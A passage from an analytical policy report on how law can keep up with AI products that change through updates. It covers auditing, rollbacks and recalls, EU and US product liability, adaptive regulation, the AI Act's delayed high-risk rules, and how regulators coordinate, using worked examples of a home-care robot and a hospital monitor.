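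Timing is the larger problem. The arrangement calls for "regular" audits but sets no interval. If the manufacturer releases an update every two weeks, an annual audit examines one version out of 26. A fault that an update removes after 30 days has about an 8% chance of being present on the day of the audit.

An audit could also cover the versions released between audits if it examined records. The auditor could pick five releases from the past year, ask for each one's test results, and rerun one of the old versions to check whether the results were genuine. A major update or a cluster of complaints could trigger an extra audit. The verdict can still be pass or fail, because somebody has to decide whether the product stays on sale. But the auditor should publish the measurements behind it, so that next year's auditor can see whether a detector that passed both times fell from 97% to 91%.

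### When a company cannot simply go back

OpenAI could undo its update because the old version still existed and still worked. In November 2025, FoloToy could not return its toy bear to the old model, even if the old safeguards could have been repaired, because OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's access. Any product that runs on a rented model can lose access to earlier versions in this way.

An old version may also fail because the data and systems around it have changed. The robot's new software may have converted the owner's medication schedule into a format that the old software can't read. The manufacturer's servers may no longer accept the old version's messages. In CERRE's hospital example, the maker of the ward monitor might have adjusted its alarms to the new risk scores, so returning to the old scores would disrupt them again.

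A rollback also brings back any security flaw that the update fixed, unless the manufacturer released that fix separately. It can undo useful changes too. The update that OpenAI reversed included changes intended to improve how the model used memory and recent information.

People may resist going back to an old version of a product or giving up the one they have. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some users described the loss of a friend. A recall of an AI toy could meet the same resistance. Hinduja points out that children have always told teddy bears their secrets and been heartbroken to lose them. A parent may put off acting on a recall notice to avoid upsetting a child at bedtime. Withdrawal could also leave the robot's owner less safe, because disabling a detector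 that misses 10% of falls means losing the alarm for the other 90%, unless someone arranges a replacement first.

Authorities also need the capacity to inspect products. American regulators issued 498 notices of violation for toys in roughly the first half of 2025, for problems such as lead, banned chemicals and missing labels. About four million small parcels of all kinds were entering the country every day, and the toy industry's trade association complained that there were too few port inspectors. An inspector can send a toy bear to a laboratory for a lead test. To find the fault in the Kumma bear, an inspector would have had to set up an account, connect the bear to the internet and talk to it for an hour, then repeat the process after the next update.

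In the EU, many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI Act authorities. Even an authority with legal powers of access can examine only what has been kept. To find out whether an update caused the woman to spend the night on the floor, it needs the version her robot was running, the version before it, and a way to run both on recordings made in the dark. The AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, but it doesn't explicitly require them to keep every old version in working order. If manufacturers had to preserve the last few versions, along with the settings and models they depended on, they would need some storage, and those that rent a model would face a harder negotiation with their supplier.

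## Liability for harm caused after a change

A recall stops other robots from missing falls in dim hallways, but the woman who lay on the floor until morning still has damaged kidneys and a hospital bill. Liability law determines whether the manufacturer has to pay her. Because it may have to pay for accidents, the manufacturer also has a reason to look for dangers that regulators may not have listed, such as dim hallways.

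In a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the manufacturer was careless, for example that it skipped a test any competent company would have run. Under strict liability, they have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, even if the manufacturer was careful. The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, but the original directive did not mention software and generally excused manufacturers for defects that arose after sale.

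The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), closes both gaps for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A robot sold in 2024 that receives a faulty update in 2027 is therefore covered by the 1985 rules, unless the update is a substantial modification. In that case the robot counts as newly marketed on the day of the update, which should bring it under the new rules.

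### Software, learning and defects

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or on a server, and even if it is supplied by subscription. A digital service that the robot needs for one of its functions counts as a component if the manufacturer supplies it or agrees to its connection. The rented language model that generates the robot's speech probably counts as a component, so its developer could be liable alongside the manufacturer if the model is defective. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover that model, so liability covers more here than supervision does. The household's broadband is not a component, but a robot that becomes unsafe when the connection drops may be defective.

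A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product. A manufacturer that designs a robot that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. This helps the woman in the hallway, because the robot did not cause her fall.

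Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. A recall alone does not prove this either, although a court can take it into account.

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so if a retrained model wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant has to rely on other laws.

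### Updates the manufacturer sent, and updates it didn't

Manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if it came from software, an update or a connected service within their control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can send updates, itself or through another company. Control also covers changes by others that the manufacturer authorised. Failing to forbid an app does not count as consent, so the manufacturer would not normally be liable for a defect in an app that a user's grandson installed to unlock the front door.

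Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable if its product is defective because the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe, although the directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates. If intruders use an unpatched flaw to move the robot's arm and break someone's wrist, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the intruders. If the owner negligently ignored an available patch, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation.

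A manufacturer is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. If the manufacturer can still update the product, the relevant time extends beyond the sale. For example, if a manufacturer sells robots in 2027 and researchers publish a way to find the defect in 2029, a manufacturer that still hasn't changed the robots in 2030 can hardly argue that the defect was undiscoverable when it sold them.

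Claims under the directive expire ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this period, but an ordinary update does not. For example, if a robot sold in January 2027 receives a faulty minor update in December 2036 and injures someone in February 2037, the claim will already have expired, even though the update is only two months old.

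### Which countries have adopted the directive

All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

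The delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot rely directly on a directive in a claim against a company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

### A hospital monitor with two changes

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital buys a monitor that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and sounds an alarm at 60. To reduce false alarms, the hospital raises the alarm level to 70, using a setting the manufacturer supplied. A year later, a faulty update lowers the scores of elderly patients by 10 points. An 80-year-old man then deteriorates. He would have scored 75 before the update, but now scores 65, so no alarm sounds for three hours and he suffers brain damage.

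Neither change alone would have harmed him, because a score of 75 would have set off the alarm at the hospital's threshold, and a score of 65 would have set it off at the original threshold.

| Who | Basis of the claim | What the patient must show | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Strict liability for its update | A defect, his injury and the link between them | The monitor was as safe as people could expect, and the hospital's setting was unforeseeable |
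| Hospital that only changed a supplied setting | National negligence law | Carelessness, such as raising the level without checking which patients it would miss | It followed the instructions |
| Hospital that substantially modified the monitor | Strict liability, as if it were the manufacturer | The same as against the manufacturer | The defect was in a part that it had not affected |

The manufacturer cannot argue that the monitor was safe when sold. It could blame the hospital for using the setting, but the manufacturer supplied that setting and should have expected hospitals to use it. If the court finds the monitor defective, the hospital's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

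The third row would apply if the hospital had, for instance, replaced the risk score with its own model without the manufacturer's consent, and the change met the test in product safety law. The hospital would also need to have put the modified monitor into service. The directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product not yet placed on the market, so a court might have to decide whether using a modified monitor on the hospital's own wards qualifies.

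If both are liable for €400,000, the patient can generally collect the whole sum from either. Whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the other.

The patient needs evidence that he doesn't have, and the directive helps him in several steps:

1. He presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as a chart showing his blood pressure falling for three hours without an alarm.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and the update's change record, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the monitor was defective.
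3. The court also presumes a defect if he shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A monitor without a legally required log is in breach of such a rule.
4. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.
5. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

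The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last step easier in those countries.

The patient would be wise to sue the hospital too. The directive's disclosure duty applies to defendants, so if he sued only the manufacturer, he would have to rely on national law to get the hospital's record of its settings.

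### Sharkey's case for liability during the transition

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Courts usually judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, so even a strict liability claim raises some of the same questions as a negligence case. Courts have traditionally treated software as a service, but several recent decisions treat at least some app features as products.

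Sharkey (2024) argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that products liability law can cope with products that learn. She compares them to medicines. A new drug goes through three phases of trials, but doctors learn much more about it once it reaches a larger and more varied population. The manufacturer should then report evidence of new risks to the FDA. If it doesn't, lawsuits can reveal that evidence.

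Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, considers lawsuits especially useful while regulators do not yet know what to require. She gives the example of fracking, the extraction of gas and oil by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. When it was new, nobody knew enough about the danger to groundwater to write good rules in advance. Regulators can learn from lawsuits which harms occur and which precautions work, then turn those lessons into general rules.

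Courts would place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For the hospital monitor, this is probably the manufacturer, which could test an update once at every alarm level it allows, whereas each hospital would have to repeat the work. Other cases are less clear. In 2019, the Supreme Court considered whether manufacturers of equipment such as pumps and turbines had to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey reports that the majority and dissent both used this principle, but the justices split six to three over which company was the cheapest cost avoider.

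Her argument is persuasive for a serious fault that persists across versions. It is weaker for a product that changes every two weeks, because a court may rule on a version years after the manufacturer has replaced it. A lawsuit also requires a victim who suspects that the product caused the harm, and regulators may learn nothing from a confidential settlement. The EU directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but not settlements.

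### Federal approval and updates under a plan

American device makers have a defence that the EU directive does not offer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks, or "preempts", most state claims about devices that have gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Claims about devices cleared through the 510(k) route can generally go ahead, because the FDA mainly checks whether those devices are equivalent to earlier ones. According to Sharkey, a premarket approval took the agency about 1,200 hours on average and a 510(k) review about 20.

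Nearly all AI devices reached the market without premarket approval, so their makers cannot normally rely on *Riegel*, whether or not they have updated the device. The difficult cases involve the few devices that have both premarket approval and a predetermined change control plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that such a plan can accompany an application on any of the FDA's main routes.

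Suppose the hospital monitor was one of these devices, and the faulty update passed every test in its plan. The manufacturer would argue that the FDA had approved those tests and that a jury may not demand stricter ones. Writing on a drug and device law blog, Bexis (2019) expected *Riegel* to apply as long as the FDA handled AI devices within premarket approval. Congress had not yet given these plans a legal basis. The patient would answer that the FDA had reviewed the update procedure but had never seen this version.

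Sharkey accepts that full premarket approval blocks claims about risks the FDA has already weighed, but would let a claim proceed if it presents evidence of a new risk. She expects the FDA's lighter review of planned changes to leave "ample room" for lawsuits. Bloomberg Law reported that the FDA's proposed framework for AI devices raised questions about preemption, and how preemption applies to planned updates still appears unsettled.

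Sharkey's approach suits these updates better than a blanket rule. If the FDA approved a minimum sensitivity of 85% for a group of patients, a jury that demanded 95% would be overruling the agency. But if the plan never mentioned customised alarm levels, a jury could rule on them without overruling the FDA, which made no decision about them.

A manufacturer that breaks its plan is in a weaker position, because patients can still bring claims that "parallel" federal requirements (National Law Review, 2024). A patient could therefore sue over a version that failed a test in the plan but was released anyway. Such a breach is easier to prove when the plan sets exact limits rather than vague aims.

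To avoid liability in the EU, a manufacturer that had followed an approved plan would still have to show that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement.

### Harm that nobody can trace to a version

Suppose an update raises the share of falls that the robot misses from 5% to 8%. If the new version still misses every fall the old one would have missed, the update caused three of every eight misses, and the chance that it caused any particular one is 37.5%. A victim could not show from these figures alone that the update was probably to blame, so the manufacturer might pay no compensation even though missed falls rose by 60%.

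Logs can solve much of this problem. If the robot saved video of the fall and recorded its software version, and the manufacturer kept the old detector, an expert can run that detector on the video and see whether it raises an alert. The directive's presumption about missing logs gives manufacturers a reason to keep them, but only where another law requires logging. The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

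Logs help less with harms the directive leaves out, such as discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. The European Parliament is divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

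### Small companies and insurance

People with a right to compensation may receive little if the manufacturer has no money. At the fall and injury rates assumed earlier for the ten thousand robots, a faulty update that doubled the miss rate from 5% to 10% would cause about five more serious injuries a year. At €200,000 per injury, these would cost €1 million a year, which could bankrupt a company with twelve employees. That is €100 per robot a year, which an insurance premium could cover.

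Insurers can also help prevent accidents. Sharkey points out that they collect information from many policyholders and have a reason to coach them on reducing risk. For example, an insurer could charge a manufacturer less if it releases updates in stages and measures how many falls each version misses. The maker of IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, already carries malpractice insurance and covers the liability of doctors who use it. But Sharkey wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether a wider insurance market for AI would emerge, and the EU directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance.

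If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer. If there is neither an importer nor an authorised representative, they may be able to sue the company that stores and ships the product. The robot's manufacturer can agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software supplier, but this does not limit the victim's rights against either. If everyone liable is insolvent, member states may pay victims from a compensation scheme, but they don't have to set one up.

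### Whether liability discourages updates

The law professor Ryan Abbott, whom Sharkey cites, prefers negligence to strict liability for AI because he fears strict liability would hold back valuable innovation. Sharkey replies that product liability rewards companies for taking care, and American courts already weigh a design's benefits against its risks. Both arguments are about incentives, but neither shows how many updates companies would withhold.

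Under the EU directive, liability is less likely to discourage security fixes, because a manufacturer can be liable for withholding a necessary fix as well as for releasing a bad one. It is more likely to discourage optional improvements. Suppose a new fall detector would miss 3% of falls instead of 5%, including a few that the old one caught. The people whose falls it newly misses may sue, while those it helps will never know that the old version would have missed theirs. Since a better version does not make the old one defective, the manufacturer may find it safer to release nothing. A court could avoid this result by judging the new detector by the overall safety people can expect from it, not by whether it catches every fall the old one did.

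A manufacturer could also try to escape responsibility for later defects by giving up its ability to send updates. For connected products sold after December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will prevent this during the support period, because the manufacturer must keep fixing vulnerabilities. Once that period ends, closing the update channel may end the manufacturer's control over the product. No one would then have to repair the owner's robot, and if a new defect injured her, she might not have anyone to sue.

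## Coordinating regulators and revising the rules

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, such as recruitment or policing, and set stricter requirements for the riskier ones. The model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a poem, suggest a diagnosis or produce software, so it had no single purpose that a regulator could classify. Lawmakers had to add a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that depend partly on how much compute was used to train the model.

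Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, argues that this repair succeeded only because the Act was still a draft. That is a little too strong, since the EU amended the adopted Act in July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. The episode still shows that a broadly worded rule can cover a new kind of fall detector but does not help when the law's categories no longer fit the products.

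Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, recommends adaptive regulation, meaning rules that lawmakers design from the start for orderly revision.

### Reviews, triggers and supervised trials

The simplest way to keep a rule up to date is to review it on a schedule. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, favour repeated reviews over a single one, because technology and evidence keep changing after the first review. They found three kinds of review duty in American statutes. Some require an agency to review a rule "from time to time", at least one lets a state governor request a review, and others set an interval, which ranged from one to eight years in their sample. Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews that a statute specifically required.

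The interval between reviews should be shorter where products change quickly and longer where each review costs the agency and companies a lot. Bennear and Wiener found little research on how to choose it.

A rule can also change, or come up for review, when a measured condition is met. For example, a law could require a review once authorities receive 50 reports of missed falls in a year. This can be faster than a scheduled review, but it responds only to what somebody has decided to count, and companies could delay it by reporting less.

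In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under an authority's supervision, for a limited time and under an agreed plan, sometimes with exemptions from particular rules. Britain's AI Airlock is a sandbox for medical AI. The European Union's July amendment allows the AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level, with priority access for smaller companies. The amendment also lets makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox, subject to safeguards.

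Schrepel regards sandboxes as controlled experiments that can reveal products the ordinary rules would have suppressed. But sandboxes provide weaker evidence than controlled experiments, because companies volunteer and officials watch them closely. A home-care robot that does well in 20 supervised homes may do worse in 10,000 ordinary ones.

An authority can also test its own rules. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) suggests that agencies sometimes design a rule so that they can measure its effect and readjust it. For instance, an authority could randomly assign half of robot manufacturers to report performance monthly and the other half quarterly. If monthly reporting did not reveal faults sooner, the authority could drop it.

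### Reviews that worked and reviews that lapsed

American limits on particles in the air have followed the evidence fairly well. In 1977, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. Outside scientists check a summary of the research, and EPA officials then decide whether to change the limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the reviews. According to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), the standard originally covered all suspended particles. When studies linked the harm mainly to smaller ones, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later set limits for those under 2.5. But it often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits.

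Another American effort produced little more than a list. Following a mandate from Congress, the White House budget office asked the public which federal rules needed adjustment. In 2002, it reported that people had named 71 rules, and it selected 23 that the responsible agencies would have to defend in writing. It had apparently abandoned the effort by 2004.

This was closer to the usual result. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives to revise existing rules and found only five that both gathered new evidence and used it. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any of these reviews had happened. Some officials said they could hardly afford to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. Agencies also risk looking weak if they change their minds. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles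 and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, partly blame a mismatch between the goals of reviews and the institutions that carry them out.

In all five successful programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided on the rule. A law on AI products could copy this by having independent scientists assess the evidence, giving them a research budget, and requiring the authority to publish its reasons if it leaves the rule unchanged.

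### Measuring whether a law can adapt

Schrepel assessed eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 criteria. These cover how authorities monitor a law's effects, what triggers a revision, which parts they can change and how, and who is responsible for learning from experience. Nearly all the laws schedule reviews, typically every three to five years, but only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives regulators near-continuous access to data. None of the eight lets a national authority start a formal revision.

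The AI Act provides comparatively well for its own revision. The Commission must reconsider the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year, and broader parts of the Act every four years. A board of national representatives can recommend amendments. The Cyber Resilience Act has its first general review only in 2030. Under that Act, the Commission can on its own change which product categories need stricter assessment, but changing a core definition takes new legislation.

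These criteria measure what a law provides for, not whether anyone acts on it. The six American promises of regular review would have scored well for their timetables. A better test would also count how many reviews took place on time, how many led to a change, and how many of those changes achieved their aim.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

Under the AI Act's original timetable, the high-risk requirements would have applied to listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European standards bodies were due to deliver technical standards in 2025 that would show companies how to comply, but they fell behind. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and many countries were late in naming their authorities.

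According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the requirements apply to listed uses six months, and to regulated products twelve months, after it confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available. The latest start dates would have been 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The adopted law drops the need for confirmation and keeps those two dates.

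The condition could only have made the rules apply earlier. If the Commission had confirmed the standards in January 2027, the rules for recruitment software would have applied from July, five months earlier than they now will. Lawmakers dropped the condition to give companies fixed dates to plan around. Neither version protects companies if the standards are delayed again. If the standards appear in October 2027, a recruitment vendor will have two months to apply them.

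According to the EU's explanatory text, starting on time would have raised costs sharply and led countries to apply the rules differently. This is a good argument for delaying requirements such as accuracy and robustness, because without a standard two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same product. It is a weaker argument for delaying duties such as logging events and reporting serious incidents, which a company can begin before anyone agrees on a test method. Lawmakers could have imposed those duties first, at least in countries that had an authority to receive the reports.

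The delay leaves a larger gap for some products than for others. A medical device still needs an assessment under medical device law. Recruitment software has to comply with discrimination and data protection law, but the requirement to assess it before sale doesn't start until December 2027. The delay also gives companies longer to put products on the market under the exemption for existing designs.

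A shortage of assessors could also cause problems. Under certain conditions, the amendment lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's rules for those products apply. By then, the bodies will need a designation under the AI Act, and the amendment lets them submit a single application covering both the Act and the product law.

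The EU is handling a similar delay differently under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), the Commission proposed in July 2026 to give the standards bodies two more months for the standards due that year, but did not propose changing the law's dates. Buyers would still get the protection on time, but manufacturers would have two months less to work with the finished standards.

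### One hospital monitor and its authorities

Even if every rule is up to date, several may apply to the same product. One example would be the hospital monitor that scores patients' risk and sounds an alarm, if it were connected to the hospital's network and the manufacturer's servers.

| Aim | Main EU law | Who must comply | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act from August 2028 | Manufacturer | An independent assessment body before sale, then the national medical device authority |
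| Security of the product | The same two laws | Manufacturer | The same bodies |
| Privacy | GDPR | Hospital, and the manufacturer when it handles patient data | Data protection authority |
| Resilience of the service | NIS2 Directive, on the cybersecurity of essential services | Hospital | National cybersecurity authority |

The Cyber Resilience Act is not in the table because it exempts medical devices, which already have security requirements in their own law. The AI Act avoids another overlap by normally leaving supervision to the authority already responsible for the product.

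Before sale, the manufacturer can already put much of its evidence in a shared file, because the AI Act allows one set of technical documentation and one quality system to cover both the Act and medical device law. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must explain how to combine the two laws' requirements. By 2 August 2027, it is due to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited.

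Regulators coordinate less when something goes wrong. Suppose intruders switch off the monitor's alarms and copy patient records, and a patient dies. The hospital must warn the cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within 72. The manufacturer must report the death to the medical device authority within 10 days. If each report takes 10 hours to write, including 6 on facts common to all three, writing the common part once would reduce the total from 30 hours to 18.

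Getting the same facts to all three authorities matters more than the 12 hours saved. If the device authority hears only about an alarm that failed to sound, and the cybersecurity authority only about a cyberattack, neither may realise that other hospitals run the same vulnerable software version. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws, including the GDPR and NIS2. Such a system should let the hospital send its 24-hour warning before the manufacturer has established the cause, and should not give every authority the patients' records.

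A shared file cannot resolve a conflict between duties. The amended AI Act allows companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not suffice, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The original test data may therefore no longer exist when an auditor wants to check whether an update has reintroduced the bias. The company could keep the test method and overall results, but repeating the test would require new data.

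### Choosing what to inspect

Authorities cannot examine every product, and inspecting the one with the most frightening fault does not always prevent the most injuries. Suppose a connected heater injures two people a week, and complaints will lead to a recall within a week whether or not anyone inspects it. An inspection can prevent at most two injuries. Now suppose an update to ten thousand home-care robots raises the share of falls they miss from 5% to 10%. At the rates assumed earlier, this causes only one extra serious injury every ten weeks, but it might take a year for anyone to notice. An inspection that finds the fault after four weeks would prevent about five serious injuries.

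An authority should therefore first inspect products whose failures are serious and unlikely to come to light otherwise. Medical software whose answers few users can judge should rank high. A chatbot whose faults users share online within hours can rank lower, unless its users are children or otherwise unlikely to complain. The authority should also choose some of the products it inspects at random, perhaps one in five, so that it doesn't look only for risks it already knows about.

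Manufacturers can run the routine tests, record versions and monitor performance, because they have to do most of this anyway to maintain the product. The authority can rerun a sample of the tests. It should itself make the decisions in which the company has the strongest interest, such as whether a fault is serious enough for a recall.

If the authority can hire only a few specialists, it needs a statistician to judge test results, a software engineer to run old and new versions side by side, and a security tester. Small authorities could share such a team. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write the rules. Congress made the board independent of the transport department in 1975, after critics said the government and an aircraft maker had resisted its advice on faulty cargo doors. McCray and colleagues report that the board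 had issued well over 10,000 recommendations and authorities had carried out more than 80% of them.

Good data would make these specialists more productive. Schrepel argues that it is disproportionate to demand that companies supply data regulators cannot process, and recommends machine-readable reports. Georgetown Law (2025) proposes that the law create "governance seams" in networked systems to make oversight easier. For the robot, this could mean a standard connection that sends the authority usage and alert figures for each software version, so an inspector can see which versions to test.

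### Regulating only what someone can verify

The Swedish Board recommended regulating only what can be verified. Taken literally, this could exempt the most opaque products. A company that kept no logs and used a model nobody could explain would face fewer duties than a careful competitor.

The principle makes more sense as advice on how to word a requirement. A regulator can't verify "Summaries must contain everything important" for every future summary, but it could require evidence that fewer than 1% of summaries omit a fact clinicians consider important. If clinicians check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no such omission, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Nobody has to understand how the model works, but the clinicians have to agree on which facts are important.

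The 2026 amendment contains such a rule, banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the explanatory text, the ban also covers systems intended for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can repeat a request and see what the system produces without knowing how the model works.

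If a manufacturer cannot provide the required evidence, the regulator can restrict how the product is used instead of dropping the requirement. It might allow the summary tool to draft letters that a doctor checks against the record, but not to replace the record. Some effects, such as what years of talking to a toy do to a child, will still be unknown when the product goes on sale. The regulator can still check whether the company limits daily use or gives researchers access to data. These measures do not prove that the toy is harmless, and the regulator should not claim that they do.

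### Objections to changing the rules

Companies need to know the rules before they design a product. Bennear and Wiener add that companies may put off complying if they expect a review to relax a rule. The AI Act's delay gave companies some reason to wait. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and the law firm Garrigues wrote that its publication came "at the very last minute". It moved the deadline back 16 months, so companies that had prepared for August had spent money earlier than they needed to.

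Schrepel replies that legal certainty requires a predictable process, not permanent rules. He compares adaptive rules to traffic lights in Amsterdam that respond to waiting cyclists without confusing anyone. But a manufacturer has to know which tests its product will face in two years, while a cyclist only needs to know the light's current colour. The comparison works better if the law also guarantees notice, for example by applying new requirements only 18 months after adoption, except in emergencies. Reviews can also make a rule easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to change it.

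Regular reviews also give industry more opportunities to lobby. McCray and colleagues speculate that consumer and environmental groups may fear being outspent if they have to defend the same rule repeatedly. It helps to separate the scientific assessment from the political decision, and to publish who asked for a change and on what evidence. Schrepel would also let member states that together represent at least 35% of the EU's population demand a review, so that the process does not depend on the Commission alone. Patients' groups would still have less money than software companies, so governments could pay them to take part.

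Each revision also costs small companies more per employee. If adjusting to a new rule costs €40,000, that is about €3,300 per employee for a company with 12 staff and €40 for one with 1,000. Schrepel answers that outdated rules are expensive too, and that reviews can relax requirements as well as tighten them. He offers no measurements, so it is unclear how often small companies would benefit overall. The July amendment extends a simplified quality system from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. Reducing their paperwork is sensible, but making their performance tests easier would not be, because an undetected fall is equally dangerous whatever the size of the manufacturer.

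### When countries revise their rules separately

The Swedish Board worried about trade barriers, and adaptive rules could add to them. If a manufacturer sells in five markets, and each reviews its rules every four years on its own timetable, it will face more than one review a year on average. It may also have to maintain a different version for each market, which would weaken the safety evidence. If ten thousand robots were divided equally among five versions, each version would take five times as long to accumulate the same hours of use as a single version running on all of them.

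World Trade Organization rules limit how quickly a country can change its technical rules for products. Governments must announce draft rules that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade, and give other countries time to comment. Except in urgent cases, they should normally leave at least six months between publishing a rule and applying it. A law that tightened a limit immediately when accidents passed a threshold could conflict with these requirements. A law that started a review at that threshold would comply more easily, and the authority could still recall a dangerous product at once.

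Countries can reduce these costs without adopting identical rules. They could hold their reviews in the same year and accept the same test results, even if one requires a fall detector to catch 90% of falls and another 95%. The manufacturer would then test each version once. Some differences between their rules are also useful. If one country allows robots to learn during use and another does not, regulators in both can compare the results, as long as they measure missed falls the same way.
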